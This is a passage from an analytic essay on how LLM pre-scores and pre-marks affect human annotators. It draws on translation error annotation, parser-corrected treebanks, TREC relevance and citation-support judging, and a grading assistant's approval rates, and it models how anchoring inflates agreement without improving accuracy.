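Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan tested this kind of help with error span annotation (ESA), in which an annotator marks each faulty stretch of a translation as a minor or major error and then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, a tool that prompts OpenAI's GPT-4 marked suspected errors first. The researchers chose a tool that tends to flag too much, because annotators can delete a false mark faster than they can search for a missed error. Twenty-one professional translators removed, added or changed marks,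 then scored each segment. GPT-4 supplied no scores, so it could affect the translators' scores only through its marks.

The material came from the 2023 competition of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. It consisted of 207 English segments, each with 13 German translations, one by a human translator and 12 by machine systems. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the results are for review with a much weaker model than today's.

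| | Unaided | With GPT-4's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Reported time per marked error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Marked errors per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two annotators' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correlation between an annotator's scores two months apart | 0.22 | 0.49 |

The saving per segment was about 10%. The apparent saving per error is much larger, but it is a poor measure of the annotators' work because GPT-4 had already marked an average of 1.51 errors per segment. An annotator who accepted all of them after 10 seconds would have recorded an error about every 7 seconds. The unaided figure of 71 seconds per error is also hard to explain, since 58 seconds per segment divided by 0.45 errors per segment gives 129.

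Many of the additional marks may still have been real errors. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) compared several groups working on the same translations. The eight bilingual annotators who produced the unaided figures marked 0.45 errors per segment, a second unaided group marked 1.00, and the experts in WMT's own, more detailed annotation marked 3.37. The experts marked 93% of the errors that the first group found, while the first group marked only 29% of the experts'. By the experts' standard, the unaided annotators missed many errors, and GPT-4's marks brought the count closer to the experts'. Time per error also depends heavily on who does the work. If the second group had also taken 58 seconds per segment, its time per error would have been less than half the first group's.

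The saving of 6 seconds per segment is uncertain because different people did the assisted and unaided work, and because annotators took breaks. Kocmi and colleagues warn that pauses of minutes or hours distort the times. They report a median of 29 seconds for unaided annotation, half the figure in the later study. The true saving could also be larger, because annotators gained most of their speed early on and those who worked with GPT-4's marks each had fewer segments to practise on.

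The researchers found that annotators left GPT-4's marks unchanged in about 65% of segments, so *p* in the cost model was about 0.35. If correcting a segment added 20 seconds, then reading, checking and scoring took about 45 of the 52 seconds per segment. Some corrections were unnecessary, because annotators often moved or resized a mark by deleting it and drawing a new one, although its exact position had no effect on the score. Better instructions could have saved some of this time, but even removing every correction would have saved only about 7 seconds per segment.

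### How much the marks influenced the annotators

Zouhar and colleagues conclude that automation bias was low. Annotators made as many edits at the end of the task as at the beginning, so there was no sign that they checked less as they got used to the tool. That comparison would not reveal someone who relied on the tool too much from the start, so the researchers also planted errors that GPT-4's marks did not cover. They replaced part of a translation with random words, so that a sentence about a postponed meeting ended with "squirrels are never".

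Assisted annotators marked the planted error in 71% of cases, compared with 56% for unaided annotators. The marks elsewhere in the segment evidently did not stop them from reading the rest. After a document with a planted error, they accepted 73% of GPT-4's suggestions, down from 84% in the document before. They seem to have noticed that the tool had missed something and become more careful.

Assisted annotators' scores were less sensitive to the planted errors. When annotators scored both the original translation and the damaged version, they gave the damaged version a lower score in 86% of cases without assistance but only 76% with it. The researchers average this result with two others based on marks, giving an overall pass rate of 69% with assistance and 65% without. The average hides the drop in the scoring result, which matters more here because the ranking of translation systems depends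 on the scores.

Assisted annotators' scores seem to have been less sensitive to the damage because they rated the original translations lower, at 75.8 on average compared with 79.5 for the unaided group. Both groups gave the damaged translations an average of 52.6. The originals already contained more than two marked errors on average, so adding another may have made less difference. This would not mean that annotators overlooked the nonsense, but it still makes the scores less informative about how good a translation is.

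The overall average also fell by 5.1 points, from 81.8 to 76.7, when annotators saw GPT-4's marks. The change of annotators could explain part of this. However, the second unaided group in the earlier study, who were translators like the assisted group, averaged 84.5, which makes the gap larger. Seeing the highlighted faults probably lowered people's scores. The lower scores could be more accurate, given how many errors the experts found. They could also be too harsh, since we don't know what scores the same annotators would have given without the marks.

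These results rule out widespread approval without reading, at least for errors as obvious as random words. However, the lower average suggests that the marks still had a substantial influence on the scores.

### Fewer segments to review

The largest saving in the study came from filtering. GPT-4 found no errors in 23.8% of the segments, and annotators left 88% of those unmarked and gave them an average score of 95. When the researchers gave all these segments a score of 100 without human review, only one of the 78 pairs of systems changed order. An organisation that only wants a ranking could therefore have saved almost a quarter of its budget, but it would have missed any errors in the filtered segments.

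The researchers take the small number of added marks as evidence that GPT-4 misses few errors. But the annotators had seen GPT-4's empty result before they looked, so their agreement with it is weak evidence. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports a more independent comparison. Two automatic detectors, one of them the same tool with the newer GPT-4o, found 81–85% of the errors that WMT's ESA annotators had marked, but only 36–49% of those marked by another group of human ESA annotators. A detector can appear to miss very little when the people it is compared with also missed a lot. If it misses half of the errors, a reviewer who checks only its suggestions will miss them too.

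Zouhar and colleagues also estimate how many annotations a reliable ranking requires. They repeatedly drew small samples of segments and counted how often two systems came out in the same order as in the full data. With 40 source segments, the orders matched 92.4% of the time for assisted scores and 90.3% for unaided ones. They estimate that 2,000 assisted annotations would give as stable a ranking as 2,500 unaided ones.

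GPT-4's marks alone reached 93.1% in the same test. The test compares each method only with its own full results, so it measures reliability, not validity. Shared marks can pull scores together, just as a shared pre-score does, although the researchers argue that automation bias cannot explain the stability of the assisted scores, because people assigned them. Better evidence is that the assisted scores correlated somewhat more closely than the unaided scores with the experts' annotations, which did not involve GPT-4's marks.

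The ranking should be treated with caution because both GPT-4's own marks and the assisted scores put a translation system built on GPT-4 first, while the experts' annotations clearly put the human translation first. Zouhar and colleagues treat this as a sign of self-preference and suggest using different models for the marks. They also advise against using assisted annotations to evaluate automatic metrics, because the annotations would favour the metric that produced the marks.

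### What later translation campaigns did

In a later WMT campaign, described in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the errors themselves, and the organisers saved effort in other ways. They used automatic metrics to choose about 18 systems for each language pair, then had people evaluate only half of the test material. They chose the source texts that systems had translated most differently, because texts that every system translates in almost the same way contribute little to a ranking.

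They also dropped the quality-control checks of earlier years, which they considered costly and unreliable. Instead, every annotator for a language completed the same task, which shows who is unusually strict or lenient. Planted errors are the same kind of check as those dropped, so this slightly weakens the case for low automation bias.

The human scores revealed a large error in the automatic ranking, which placed the system Shy-hunyuan-MT first for all but one language pair. People rated it considerably lower than the best systems. The annotators could find this error because they had not started from the metrics' output. They could not have found that the metrics had wrongly excluded a good system, because they would not have scored it.

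Average times in the campaign ranged from 23 to 101 seconds per segment, and neither speed nor the number of marked errors predicted how well annotators agreed. The two English–Ukrainian annotators were the fastest, at about 0.3 seconds per source word. If they also read the translation, they were reading six or seven words a second, well above ordinary reading speed. They may have skimmed, or they may have remembered source texts they had already seen with another system's translation. Their scores correlated at 0.64, compared with 0.23 for the English–Chinese annotators, who took 96 seconds per segment. Annotators can therefore work very fast without any help from a model, and good agreement doesn't prove that they have read everything.

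Showing several translations together can save time without relying on a model's judgement. In the main experiment in *Contrastive ESA*, professional translators assessed Japanese translations of English texts, seeing between one and four versions at once. With three versions, the time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds (31%), and the annotators agreed more closely. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that one reason is that people don't have to reread the source for each translation.

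A simple calculation estimates how much this could explain. If *k* translations share a time *s* for the source and each needs a further time *t*, the time per segment is *s*/*k* + *t*. The measured times for one and two translations, 77.8 and 55.4 seconds, imply that *s* is about 45 seconds and *t* about 33. Three translations should then take 48 seconds each and four should take 44. They took 54 and 59, so comparing several versions seems to add time. The calculation still suggests that understanding the source can take a large share of the time for paragraph-length texts. This is less favourable to the objection about reading time than the results for 18-word segments were.

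The time per error fell by only 13% with three translations on the screen, because annotators marked 1.5 errors per segment, compared with 1.9 when they saw one translation at a time. With two on the screen, the time per segment fell by 29% but the time per error rose slightly. Every system also received a higher average score with three translations on the screen than with one, perhaps because annotators became better at recognising acceptable alternatives or because they overlooked more errors. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered a translation's score by about half a point out of 100 on average.

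WMT (2026) has since announced that it would use this method to collect that year's human assessments, which would be the standard for testing automatic metrics. This purpose would be a good reason to avoid pre-filled errors, given the warning by Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, but the campaign's annotation software still offers them as an option. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes this software and another way to reduce the number of annotations, by sending people more translations from the systems that are doing best. This finds the best system sooner but provides less information about the others.

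They also compared the software with the older program that annotators had used in the pre-filling study. Ten bilingual annotators assessed 540 translations without pre-filled errors and took an average of 124 seconds per item, compared with 145 in the older program. The 14% difference is within the margin of error but larger than the 10% that pre-filled errors appeared to save. An organisation that introduces pre-scores and new software at the same time could easily credit the model with time saved by the software.

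### Leaving confident labels to the model

*The Human Side of ML Engineering* (Azamnouri, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Ahmed and colleagues in which language models replaced 9–33% of the manual effort of annotating software-related material. Agreement between raters showed no statistically significant change, as long as items were routed to the model according to its confidence.

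In the cost model, removing 9–33% of the items and having people score the rest from scratch would cut the average time from 60 seconds to between 40 and 55. The largest saving is close to what review and filtering achieve together in the earlier example. People don't need to see a pre-score on the remaining items, so their judgements can stay blind. The percentage of time saved may be smaller than the percentage of items removed, because people often take longest on the items a model is unsure about. The lack of a significant change in agreement is only modestly reassuring, because a small study can miss a real change.

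Reports of much larger savings usually leave out review time. Azamnouri and colleagues also cite a study by Croxford and colleagues in which a language model assessed clinical material in 96% less time than human experts, but that figure doesn't include time spent checking the results. If an expert takes 60 seconds to score an item, a model that takes 96% less time needs 2.4 seconds. Adding the 51 seconds of review from the earlier example brings the total to about 53 seconds and reduces the saving to 11%.

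## What agreement between reviewers, and with the model, shows

An organisation may report that two reviewers gave nearly the same scores, or that reviewers changed few of the model's scores, as evidence that the reviewed scores are sound. Both kinds of agreement rise when reviewers see the same model score before giving their own, whether or not the final scores improve. In the translation study, for example, annotators' scores agreed more closely when they worked from GPT-4's marks.

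### Why a shared pre-score raises agreement

The weighted average introduced earlier explains the rise. Let *T* be the score an item deserves. Each reviewer's own score is *T* plus a personal error, *e*₁ or *e*₂, and the pre-score is *T* plus the model's error, *m*. If both reviewers give the pre-score a weight of *w*, they record

*R*₁ = *T* + (1 − *w*)*e*₁ + *wm*

*R*₂ = *T* + (1 − *w*)*e*₂ + *wm*

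As *w* grows, the personal errors shrink and the reviewers share more of the model's error. Both changes make the two scores more alike, but sharing the model's error doesn't bring them closer to *T*.

Consider a constructed case in which *T*, *e*₁, *e*₂ and *m* are independent and each has a variance of 1. A correlation is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. The two reviewed scores have *T* and *wm* in common, so their covariance is 1 + *w*². Each has a variance of 1 + *w*² + (1 − *w*)². The correlation between the two reviewers is therefore

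(1 + *w*²) / (1 + *w*² + (1 − *w*)²)

A reviewed score and the deserved score have only *T* in common, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is

1 / √(1 + *w*² + (1 − *w*)²)

The same method gives a correlation of (1 + *w*) / √(2(1 + *w*² + (1 − *w*)²)) between a reviewed score and the pre-score. The table gives the results for three values of *w*.

| Weight on the pre-score (constructed case) | Correlation between two reviewers | Correlation with the model | Correlation with the deserved score |
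|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blind) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.74 |

Agreement and accuracy both improve when reviewers go from scoring blind to giving the pre-score a weight of 0.5. Raising the weight to 0.9 brings agreement close to 1 but loses most of the gain in accuracy. Reviewers who copied the pre-score would agree perfectly and be exactly as accurate as blind reviewers, whose scores correlate with each other at only 0.50. The model's apparent accuracy also rises with the weight, as GPT-4's did in the experiment with suggested labels, although the model is the same in every row.

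A second reviewer also adds less than the agreement figure suggests. Averaging the scores of two blind reviewers raises the correlation with the deserved score from 0.71 to 0.82. But at a weight of 0.9, the correlation is 0.74 for both a single reviewer and the average of two, because the two reviewers make nearly the same error.

A worse model can produce closer agreement between reviewers. Suppose the variance of the model's errors is 4 instead of 1, and reviewers still give the pre-score a weight of 0.5. The correlation between reviewers' scores then rises from 0.83 to 0.89, but their correlation with the deserved score is only 0.67, lower than when reviewers score blind. This could easily happen if reviewers didn't notice that an updated model had become less accurate.

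A high correlation between independent raters would be good evidence that their scores track the deserved scores. Under the assumptions above, the correlation of one blind score with the deserved score is the square root of the correlation between two blind raters, so 0.50 implies 0.71. For reviewers who give the model's score a weight of 0.9, the same rule would give more than 0.99, but the true figure is 0.74. A constant bias in the model would not change any number in the table.

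### What an approval rate shows

Even when reviewers have approved most of a model's scores, concluding that the model is accurate requires several more assumptions. People often draw this conclusion from the approvals alone.

The argument depends on reviewers having checked the scores they approved. An unchanged score looks the same in the log whether the reviewer read the essay twice or approved the score without reading it.

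It also assumes that a reviewer who did check would have given roughly the same score on her own. A reviewer who would have given the answer about the seasons a 6 may see an 8 and decide it is close enough. Her approval shows that she can tolerate an 8, and her tolerance depends partly on how much work it is to change the score and explain why.

Reviewers' judgement must be right as well. If reviewers and the model both give too much credit for fluent writing, they will agree on well-written wrong answers even when the reviewers score blind. The approved items must also be typical of the ones the conclusion is about. If a filter removed items before review, a 95% approval rate covers only the items that people saw.

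A rising approval rate is harder to interpret than a single figure because it looks like evidence that the model is improving. Agilix Labs (2026), a company that sells learning software to schools, reports a rising rate for its grading assistant, BusyBee. The assistant suggests a score and a comment on each piece of work, and a teacher must approve them before the student sees a grade. Teachers approved 48% of suggestions without edits when the product launched and 63% a year later. The company measured this across 3 million submissions and presents the increase as a sign of growing trust.

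Teachers' rising approval of the suggested grades is probably a sign of growing trust, but it doesn't show that the grades became more accurate. Teachers would approve more suggestions if the suggestions improved, but also if they checked them less carefully. The sample of 3 million submissions is large enough to rule out chance, but its size doesn't help to choose between these explanations.

A simple formula shows how similar they look. Let *s* be the share of suggestions that teachers approve without checking, and *q* the share that would survive a careful check. The approval rate is then

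*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*

Agilix Labs reports only the approval rates. The other percentages in this table are made up to fit them.

| | At launch | A year later, if only checking weakened | A year later, if only suggestions improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved without checking (*s*) | 20% | 43% | 20% |
| Would survive a careful check (*q*) | 35% | 35% | 54% |
| Approved without edits | 48% | 63% | 63% |

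The company could distinguish between the two explanations by asking teachers to mark a random sample of work before they see the suggestion. The share of suggestions that matched these blind marks would have risen if the suggestions had improved, and stayed the same if only the checking had weakened.

Other changes could also have raised the approval rate. Teachers who disliked the product may have stopped using it, leaving the more trusting ones. Schools may have started using it for easier assignments. If editing a comment counts as an edit, better comments could have raised the rate without any change in the scores. The grading model may have become much better, but the rise in approvals doesn't establish that it did.

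### Annotators who corrected a parser

Language researchers met this problem long before LLM judges existed. Many collections of grammatically annotated sentences began as a program's output, which people then corrected. The practice goes back to the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text from the early 1990s. Mitchell Marcus and colleagues reported in 1993 that annotators agreed on the part of speech of 92.8% of words when they worked from scratch, and 96.5% when they corrected a program's labels. Marcus's team concluded that correction was faster and produced more consistent, higher-quality labels. In 2010, Karën Fort and Benoît Sagot examined how such pre-tagging influences annotators.

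*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the program's draft biased the result. The study also included parsing, working out how the words in a sentence depend on each other. In "she reads books", "books" depends on "reads" as its object. The annotators were five MIT students who had trained for two months and then annotated for five months.

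The experiment used 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, the researchers randomly assigned five students to different jobs. One annotated the sentence from scratch, and a second corrected that annotation. A third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. The students making corrections did not know whether their draft came from a person or a program. Their corrections produced three reference versions of the sentence, which the fifth student ranked wherever they differed.

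The researchers then scored both parsers against each reference. The table gives the percentage of words for which the parser chose the same dependency and relation type as the reference.

| Reference | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human draft, corrected by a person | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's draft, corrected by a person | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's draft, corrected by a person | 84.4% | 87.9% |

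The two parsers scored practically the same against the human draft, but each scored three to four points higher than the other when the annotators had corrected its own draft to produce the reference. A researcher comparing the parsers would therefore have reached a conclusion that depended on which parser's output the annotators had corrected.

Each parser also scored about 2.5 points higher, on average, against the other's corrected draft than against the human one. The parsers' outputs shared some patterns, and annotators who corrected one parser's output left some of these patterns in place. Testing a model against references made by correcting a different model's output therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

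The parsers' error rates fell by about 36% on average when the reference came from their own corrected output, so annotators left in place roughly a third of the labels that the human reference would have counted as wrong. This happened despite the annotators' long training and a layout designed to prevent passive approval. Each line had a marker that they had to remove if they approved everything.

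Some of the labels they left unchanged could have been acceptable alternatives, so the higher scores do not prove that the references were worse. The fifth student's rankings address this question. Where the human reference and the one based on Turbo differed, the judges preferred the human version in 62–64% of cases. For RBG, they preferred it in 57–61% of cases, and the preference was not statistically significant for parts of speech. The parser drafts lowered the quality of the references, although the judges preferred the corrected parser version in more than a third of the cases where the two differed.

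The damage came mostly from labels that only one parser had produced. When an annotator approved such a label and it differed from the human reference, judges preferred the reference 74–85% of the time, compared with only 52–58% when both parsers had produced the label. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that annotators correct the labels on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch. Annotators would still save much of the time, but they wouldn't see a parser's label where it is most likely to mislead them.

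However, the human references had an advantage in the comparison. Two people had worked on each of them, an annotator and a corrector, but only one person had corrected each parser draft. This extra work may explain some of the difference in quality. It might also explain why Marcus and colleagues found the opposite, since they compared corrected labels with unreviewed annotations made from scratch. The judges had also trained with the annotators and may have shared their habits. These objections apply more to the quality comparison than to the scores in the table, where each parser scored highest against its own corrected draft.

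Another experiment measured agreement without a shared draft. Two students independently annotated each of 300 newspaper sentences, and separate reviewers corrected the two annotations. Review raised agreement on dependencies and relations from 88.3% to 90.3%. This gain is better evidence of improvement than the one Marcus and colleagues found, because the reviewers corrected different drafts and could not have copied the same mistake from a program.

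### Filtered and post-edited labels at TREC

Researchers have compared blind scoring, filtering and post-editing within a single search evaluation campaign. In 2024, 19 teams submitted 77 runs to a retrieval task at TREC, which is organised by NIST, the American standards institute. A run is one system's ranked results for a common set of queries, in this case taken from recent Bing searches. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o's labels, produced with Umbrela, with those of NIST assessors. Both graded passages from 0 (non-relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant).

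For each query, the organisers pooled the top 20 passages from the runs. For 27 queries, assessors saw the whole pool without GPT-4o's grades. For another 29, they saw only the passages that GPT-4o had graded 1 or higher, still without the grades. For 30 more, they saw a similarly filtered list with the passages grouped by grade. Filtering made the pools about 40% smaller, reducing the average from 305 passages to 188 when assessors did not see the grades and from 332 to 195 when they did.

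The organisers ranked the runs with the assessors' labels and again with GPT-4o's, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings matched. For the run-level figure, they ranked the runs by their average score over all the queries. For the per-query figure, they calculated tau for each query and averaged the results. The scores in the table are higher when a run places the most relevant passages near the top of its first 20 results.

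| How assessors worked | Queries | Run-level tau with GPT-4o | Average per-query tau with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool, no grades shown | 27 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| Filtered pool, no grades shown | 29 | 0.885 | 0.616 |
| Filtered pool, grades shown | 30 | 0.867 | 0.718 |

In the per-query figures, as in the constructed case, agreement rises as the model has more influence on the labels. Filtering can raise agreement even though assessors never see a grade. Search evaluations normally treat unjudged passages as non-relevant, so GPT-4o's zeros go into the final labels unchecked.

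For example, for a query about cancer rates on "the east coast", an assessor who saw the whole pool gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish descent. GPT-4o gave it a 0, and the organisers agreed with GPT-4o. But if the assessor had been right, a filter would have removed the best passage before anyone saw it.

The run-level figures hardly differ, probably because averaging over about 30 queries cancels most of the random disagreement between GPT-4o and the assessors, which leaves little for filtering or anchoring to reduce. Results from smaller samples fit this explanation. With a third of the queries, the run-level tau was 0.77 for the whole pools and 0.81 for both assisted methods, although the margins of error overlap.

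Assessors who saw GPT-4o's grades changed many of them. They judged about 24% of the passages non-relevant, although GPT-4o had graded every passage at least 1. Assessors who had filtered pools but saw no grades judged 28% non-relevant. The assessors who saw grades also lowered 182 passages from the top grade to the next one and raised 75 from 1 to 3.

The per-query results are less certain than they look, because no query had labels from more than one method. Assessors also chose the queries that interested them, so the ones they post-edited may have been easier to judge. No query had a second assessor, so we don't know how closely two people would have agreed. Dietz and colleagues call uncritical approval of a model's labels the "rubber-stamp effect", and suggest measuring it by comparing fully manual labels with labels that people have verified. That comparison is much more informative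 when both sets cover the same items.

The similar rankings also hide the fact that GPT-4o graded more leniently than the assessors. When assessors saw the whole pool, they graded 52% of passages as non-relevant, while GPT-4o graded 33% of the same passages that way. Other models may share this leniency. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, every LLM gave fewer "irrelevant" labels than any human annotator.

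### The dispute over the TREC results

Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's labels can replace manual ones for comparing whole runs. They also conclude that human involvement brought no "obvious tangible benefits", because rankings from the filtered and post-edited labels were no closer to the fully manual ranking than those from GPT-4o's labels alone.

The second conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Agreement between GPT-4o's ranking and the manual one was already 0.89, so review had little room to improve it. The test also treated the wholly manual labels as correct, so any improvement on them would have counted as an error. The assisted and manual rankings came from different queries, which would lower the agreement between them even if the labels were equally good. The study shows that review brought no large gain in ranking these 77 runs, but not whether it improved the individual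 labels.

Later work has repeated the finding without these limits. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) summarises the study as showing limited benefit from human review. It also warns that inflated relevance labels can hide real differences between search systems. Comparing run rankings is a poor way to detect this problem.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reject the claim that GPT-4o's labels can replace manual ones. They point out that the high tau comes partly from a few very weak systems that any method would rank last. Among the top 20 systems, tau falls to 0.51, which means GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed about which system was better in 24% of pairs. A researcher who claims to have beaten the best existing system needs labels that are reliable at the top of the ranking.

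Some of this fall would probably occur with any two sets of labels, because the best systems are so close together that small differences can change their order. Two human assessors might also disagree on the order of many pairs among the top 20. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the differences could be noise, since assessors manually judged only 27 queries.

*It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), a later study of search across images and captions, includes the human comparison that TREC lacked. OpenAI's o3 agreed with each of three annotators at a kappa of 0.57–0.61, slightly below the 0.64–0.68 that the annotators reached with one another. According to the paper, a model's agreement with the majority vote of several people should not be treated as agreement with one person. Combining people's judgements removes some of their individual errors, so the model appears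 closer to them. In the constructed case, the pre-score correlates at 0.50 with one blind reviewer and at 0.61 with the average of three.

Clarke and Dietz predicted their most striking result, so noise can't explain it. A team led from Clarke's university submitted a run, uwc1, designed to exploit automatic evaluation. The team collected the best passages from 15 preliminary runs and used GPT-4o's judgements to order them. The run ranked fifth by GPT-4o's labels and 28th by the assessors'.

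To simulate every team doing something similar, Clarke and Dietz also reordered all the runs by GPT-4o's grades. This improved the results by the assessors' standard as well, so search developers have a good reason to use such grades. But the tau between GPT-4o's ranking and the assessors' fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and 0.44 among the top 20. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with GPT-4o's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the assessors'.

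The reply compares only wholly manual and wholly automatic labels, so it doesn't show whether human review would have corrected these rankings. Filtering without showing grades should help against a run like uwc1, because assessors would see the passages that GPT-4o had overrated and could grade them without its influence. With post-editing, the run would probably keep some of its undeserved advantage, and more if assessors relied heavily on the grades. Neither method would help a system that had found good passages which GPT-4o wrongly graded 0. Ranking uwc1 with the filtered and post-edited labels would directly test how much protection each method offers.

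### Whether citations support an answer

In one task of the same TREC campaign, systems wrote answers and cited a passage for each sentence. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared judgements of whether the cited passage supported the sentence fully, partly or not at all. NIST assessors judged 6,742 sentences from scratch on 22 queries. On 14 other queries, they judged 4,165 sentences with GPT-4o's label visible.

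Assessors gave exactly the same label as GPT-4o in 56% of cases when they labelled from scratch and 72% when they saw its label (post-editing). Correcting for chance with the published label counts gives a kappa of about 0.33 from scratch and 0.57 with post-editing. The from-scratch figure suggests that people would have chosen the model's label much less often on their own, but an organisation that had only the post-edited labels could truthfully report that people had approved 72% of the model's judgements.

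If the two sets of queries were equally difficult, assessors adopted about 37% of the labels they would otherwise have rejected. This is similar to the result of the parser experiment and about half the share that majorities of crowdworkers adopted in the experiment with suggested labels. Assessors may have skipped the sentences with those labels, or they may have read everything and relied on GPT-4o when the choice was close.

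The pattern of disagreement supports this milder explanation. When assessors judged from scratch, GPT-4o labelled 5.9% of cases as full support that the assessor labelled as no support. With post-editing the figure was 6.3%, so assessors were still willing to overturn the model on the largest differences. Agreement rose because there were fewer small disagreements, many of them about partial support. Both anchoring and reasonable deference would have this effect.

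Thakur and colleagues then gave 537 of the disagreements to another person, who judged them from scratch. For sentences that assessors had judged from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the assessor in 31%. For post-edited sentences, the figures were 52% and 37%. The researchers found that assessors had sometimes missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as treating police and security specialists as the same.

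This is useful evidence that many of the disagreements were human errors, and that deferring to GPT-4o may have improved some labels. But it rests on one person's judgement, and the sample included only sentences on which the assessor and GPT-4o disagreed. The low kappas in the study, such as 0.29 with GPT-4o and −0.03 with the assessor, therefore don't measure the general accuracy of either. Nobody judged the sentences on which they agreed. Any mistakes that assessors had accepted from GPT-4o would be among those, so we can't tell from the study how many of the additional matches were improvements.

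Meta's Llama 3.1 405B judged the same disagreements and agreed strongly with GPT-4o, with a kappa of 0.60 on the sentences that assessors had judged from scratch. The independent person's kappa with GPT-4o was about half that. Some of the agreement between the models may therefore come from shared tendencies, such as labelling about half of the sampled sentences "partial support".

### What TREC did next

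The next campaign kept post-editing for only some tasks. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevance and support labels were now either wholly manual or wholly automatic. The manual labels could therefore serve as an independent check on the automatic ones, though assessors had time to cover only 22 queries for relevance.

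The results again show that agreement about rankings can differ greatly from agreement about labels. The organisers describe automatic labels as a reliable substitute for manual ones when ranking runs. However, in a separate task that compared 36 sets of automatic relevance labels with the assessors' labels, the best set matched only 34% of them on a five-grade scale, with a kappa of 0.21. Rankings can still agree despite this much disagreement about labels if the errors affect all systems about equally, but the labels would be a poor basis for deciding whether a particular passage was relevant.

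The evaluation of written answers still used post-editing. Several models extracted the key facts that a good answer should contain, and NIST assessors rewrote, split or reclassified them. In the most manual version, assessors then checked each answer against the edited list. The overview calls this version fully manual and compares the automatic methods with it. But an automatic list of facts and the assessors' list start from the same draft, so the two are likely to agree more closely than if the assessors had written theirs from scratch. Berzak and colleagues found the same problem with parsers.

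The comparison is more informative about the final step, in which either assessors or GPT-4.1 checked answers against the same edited list. GPT-4.1 was clearly more lenient, giving higher scores than the assessors did to all 20 systems they had checked. For example, the system that scored highest under manual checking received 0.39 from assessors and 0.48 from GPT-4.1. The organisers report that the two sets of scores still ranked the systems similarly.

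Another track in 2025 used human input at an earlier stage. Its task was to predict which of many language models could answer a given question. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026) reports that NIST supplied reference answers for 37 of the 50 questions and GPT-5 compared every model's answer with them, although the organisers had planned for NIST assessors to label the models' answers. People who supply a reference answer have no pre-score to anchor them, and one answer can be used to assess any number of models. Their answers may still not be wholly independent of the models, however, because the assessors who wrote the questions had access to answers from GPT-4o and two other models.

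## Whether reviewers catch wrong scores

Reviewers who agree closely with a model may have caught most of its mistakes or hardly any. To find out which, an evaluator needs items whose correct scores she already knows, so that she can compare how reviewers respond when the model's score is wrong and when it is right.

| | Pre-score is right | Pre-score is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer leaves it | Correct acceptance | Undercorrection |
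| Reviewer changes it | Overcorrection | Correction |

The undercorrection rate is the share of wrong pre-scores that the reviewer leaves unchanged. The overcorrection rate is the share of correct pre-scores that the reviewer changes.

Suppose a model scores 100 answers and gets 20 of them wrong. Reviewers A and B each check all 100, and whenever they change a wrong score, the new score is correct.

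| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pre-scores changed, out of 20 | 15 | 4 |
| Right pre-scores changed, out of 80 | 5 | 16 |
| Share of all pre-scores changed | 20% | 20% |
| Undercorrection rate | 25% | 80% |
| Overcorrection rate | 6% | 20% |
| Right scores after review | 90 | 68 |

An organisation that recorded only how many scores its reviewers changed would see no difference between A and B. Both changed 20%, the same as the model's error rate. But B changed one in five of the right scores and one in five of the wrong ones, so her changes were unrelated to the model's mistakes. After her review, 68 scores were right, down from 80.

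Even a careful reviewer can make an accurate model's scores worse. Let *e* be the share of pre-scores that are wrong, *d* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *o* her overcorrection rate. Review increases the number of right scores only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*o*, which means that

*e* > *o* / (*d* + *o*)

Reviewer A corrects more mistakes than she introduces only if the model gets more than about 8% of answers wrong. If it got 5 in 100 wrong, she would correct about 4 of them and change about 6 right answers to wrong ones. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but correcting one large error may outweigh introducing several small ones.

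A reviewer can change a wrong score without correcting it, for example by lowering an 8 to a 7 when the answer deserves a 6. Some experiments count only whether reviewers reject the model's wrong score, while others measure how much of the error remains.

### Checking emissions figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured both undercorrection and overcorrection in a randomised experiment with 2,784 crowdworkers. Each worker looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. With each table came a suggestion such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the worker had to accept or reject. (The three scopes cover a company's own operations, the energy it buys and the rest of its supply chain.)

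The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. Experts had already established the right figures, so the answers were objective. A reviewer of essays, by contrast, may see a score that is a point too high as a matter of taste.

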